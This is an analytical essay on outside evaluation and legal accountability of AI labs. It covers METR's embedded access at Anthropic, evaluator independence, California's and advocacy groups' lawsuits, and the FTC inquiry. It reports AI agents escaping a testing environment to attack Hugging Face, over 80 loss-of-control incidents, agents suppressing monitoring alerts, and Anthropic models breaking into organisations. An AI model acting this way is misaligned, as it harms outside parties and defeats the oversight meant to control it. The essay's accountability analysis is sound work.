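An evaluator who visits only after an accident, or only when invited, will miss a lot. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, and Altman promised to admit them too. They could also see a firm's everyday work.

On October 15, Anthropic began giving six METR staff office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week assessment, which began earlier. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers, in which evaluators receive less information. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission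 to publish the results.

The table compares METR's two arrangements with Anthropic.

| Question | Eleven-week assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who decides how to assess? | METR, within limits on topics and data | METR, using whatever access it has |
| Who pays METR's staff? | METR's donors | METR's donors |
| What can Anthropic remove? | Anything not public | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design |
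| Can METR criticise the redactions? | It could say that they existed and whether they mattered | It can also say whether it thinks them justified |
| Who can end the access? | It ended on October 29 | Anthropic, since no law requires it to host METR |

The right to criticise redactions should make unjustified ones more embarrassing. But the new terms may not reveal much more of the evidence readers most wanted in November. If the reasons for Anthropic's acceleration count as details of model design, the company could remove many of the same pages again. METR's first report on the subject under the new terms will show how narrowly Anthropic interprets the exception for model design.

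OpenAI's plans were less advanced in November, when it agreed to admit outside assessors. Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, so it is unlikely to hear from anyone the company distrusts, such as the three safety researchers it dismissed in October.

Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its inspector or remove one for writing a harsh report. Neither Anthropic's evaluators nor the outside auditors in the White House accord have the inspectors' legal powers.

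### Can an evaluator afford to be rude?

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units firms use to bill for model use. METR uses these in its evaluations, research and engineering. Although it takes no money from Anthropic, it couldn't do this kind of work without Anthropic's data.

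Researchers worry that firms can influence their evaluators by controlling access and publication. Under some earlier agreements with the evaluator METR, firms had the right to approve publication. METR welcomed that the participating firms had no such right over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but still warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

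Depending on a firm for access can influence an evaluator even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose METR expects to work with a firm for ten years and thinks an especially harsh report has a one in five chance of ending the relationship. It might soften the report to protect its future work with the firm, and could sincerely believe that this served the public. METR's criticisms of Anthropic in May and November suggest that it had not softened its reports much, but outsiders can't tell what it might have written if it did not depend on access.

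Money could create a similar problem. Hendrycks claims that safety groups fear losing funding if they criticise Anthropic, and the same could one day be true of METR. Even if Anthropic never pays METR, METR's donors may come to include Anthropic's founders, who plan to give away most of their fortunes, or other shareholders. An evaluator could guard against this by publishing its donors' names and refusing gifts from anyone with a large stake in a firm it assesses. A fund that every large developer had to pay into, but that none of them managed, would be safer still, because no firm could withdraw its support over a bad report.

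### How a warning becomes evidence

A firm that harms someone by accident can often argue that nobody could have expected it, but that argument is harder to make if the firm has publicly warned of the danger. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A court will ask whether a sensible firm would have foreseen that kind of harm, because people aren't expected to guard against dangers they couldn't have imagined. The usual rule against second-hand testimony doesn't exclude a party's own words when the other side offers them, so a chief executive's blog post can become evidence against the company.

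A warning is stronger evidence of what a company knew when it closely matches the harm. An executive's statement that AI could end civilisation hardly shows that the company knew a particular test was unsafe. A written warning from its staff that nobody was properly monitoring that test would be far stronger evidence. Two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives a warning of this kind months before the July attack.

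In August, OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If its agents escaped in the same way in December, OpenAI could not plausibly say that the danger had surprised it, though the remark doesn't prove that OpenAI foresaw the attack in July.

In a lawsuit, a firm's old warnings may be awkward for both sides. A plaintiff who quotes them wants the court to take them seriously. The firm could reply that the danger was real and it took sensible precautions, or that its leaders were only speculating. The second reply might help it win, but would give the public good reason to discount its next warning. Outsiders should therefore read what a firm's lawyers write about its executives' warnings as carefully as they read the warnings.

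### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed testing environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case.

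Bonta relies on two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which means interfering with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, as a factory does when it poisons the air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighed the testing's social value.

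Much of the complaint relies on information from OpenAI. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases reported by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

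OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical reports, independent investigations and stronger safeguards. Both points have some merit, since Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests and OpenAI did publish a great deal. But other firms' accidents don't excuse OpenAI's, and its response after July cannot show that it was careful beforehand.

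Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the court finds unlawful. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than a penalty of either size.

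The case could help outsiders even if California loses, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before a trial. The court could seal some of the evidence, and a settlement could end the case before much of the evidence became public. But OpenAI would have far less control over what California saw than Anthropic had over what METR published.

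### Four groups against five firms

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund want an immediate order forbidding each firm to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

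The firms' own warnings are central to this case. The groups quote Elon Musk's 2023 remark that AI could destroy civilisation. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that an AI catastrophe might be uninsurable. They allege that the firms have no realistic plan to prevent such harm.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The groups also cite Altman's 2015 joke about AI ending the world, which CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes. Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance of disaster is more serious, but he was talking about AI's future in general, not Anthropic's next model.

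The groups must also show that they have a right to sue. Under this law, California requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that a medical association's diverted staff time could count as such a loss, but the groups would still need to prove that the firms' conduct caused theirs.

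Even then, a judge may hesitate to halt an industry over harm that might happen. Courts can forbid dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone, but they usually want good evidence that harm is likely and that a narrower order would not prevent it. A judge could more easily order safer testing than decide which models are "more capable" than the last. The groups may have a stronger case over accidents that have already happened. They cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the groups must still prove the rest of their case.

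Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other firms did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Other plaintiffs want less drastic remedies. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which would require the company to accept evaluators it now admits voluntarily. The request, still pending in November, was part of a suit Florida had filed in June, mainly over harm to children.

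### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, is also investigating AI firms. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and others, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry does not itself establish that any firm broke the law. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure could not have prompted it.

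Under federal law, a company's statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for factual claims about its products. The table applies these rules to some invented statements.

| Statement | Could deception law reach it? |
|---|---|
| "We test our models in a sealed environment", when the firm knows the seal is faulty | Yes, if it matters to customers |
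| "Our model can break into any bank", when tests show that it can't | Yes, if it helps sell the model |
| "We will delay any model that fails our safety tests", when the firm has already decided not to | Yes, but the earlier decision may be hard to prove |
| "AI could one day destroy civilisation" | Probably not, because it is a prediction about AI in general |

Deception law is therefore much easier to use against false reassurance than against false alarms. A firm could cynically predict catastrophe for publicity and stay well within the law. The law is also a poor test of good faith, because the FTC does not have to prove that a firm meant to deceive anyone. A firm could sincerely believe that its testing was safe and still break the law by saying so without evidence.

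### Will firms warn less?

The risk of lawsuits makes warnings more expensive for firms. Suppose a firm faces a $10 billion claim that it has a 20% chance of losing. If an old warning by its chief executive raises that chance to 25%, the warning costs the firm an expected $500 million. The firm's lawyers would probably have advised against giving the warning.

This could make warnings better evidence of sincerity, because the law would punish opportunistic firms more than sincere ones, as a costly signal requires. A firm that warned of a danger and then spent heavily to prevent it could show the court what it had done, while a firm that gave the same warning for publicity and did nothing would have supplied the evidence against itself.

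It could also make firms quieter, including sincere ones. They can't be sure that a jury will find their precautions adequate, and the groups' lawsuit treats Anthropic, which has warned for years, much like Meta, which has mostly played down the danger. Firms would probably cut the most useful disclosures first. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things in its August risk report that it "did not have to disclose". Specific admissions like these are more useful than general warnings about extinction, both to outsiders and to plaintiffs.

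Staying silent in public wouldn't fully protect a firm, because a court can also order it to produce internal emails. The threat of disclosure could create a worse problem if managers responded by telling staff not to put their worries in writing, because outsiders would lose those warnings and the firm's leaders might too.

So far the lawsuits show little sign of silencing the firms. On November 19, three days after California sued OpenAI and a week after the advocacy groups sued Anthropic and its rivals, Amodei said publicly that his company's hardest safety work lay ahead. A week is too short to judge the effect, though, and Anthropic had already made its most serious warnings in a prospectus that securities law required.

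Lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem before. California generally does not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. US law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs can still prove the underlying facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI could keep embedded evaluators' reports out of lawsuits while still letting courts see a firm's emails and test results. It would make candour less risky for firms, but people harmed by AI would have to do more of the investigating themselves.
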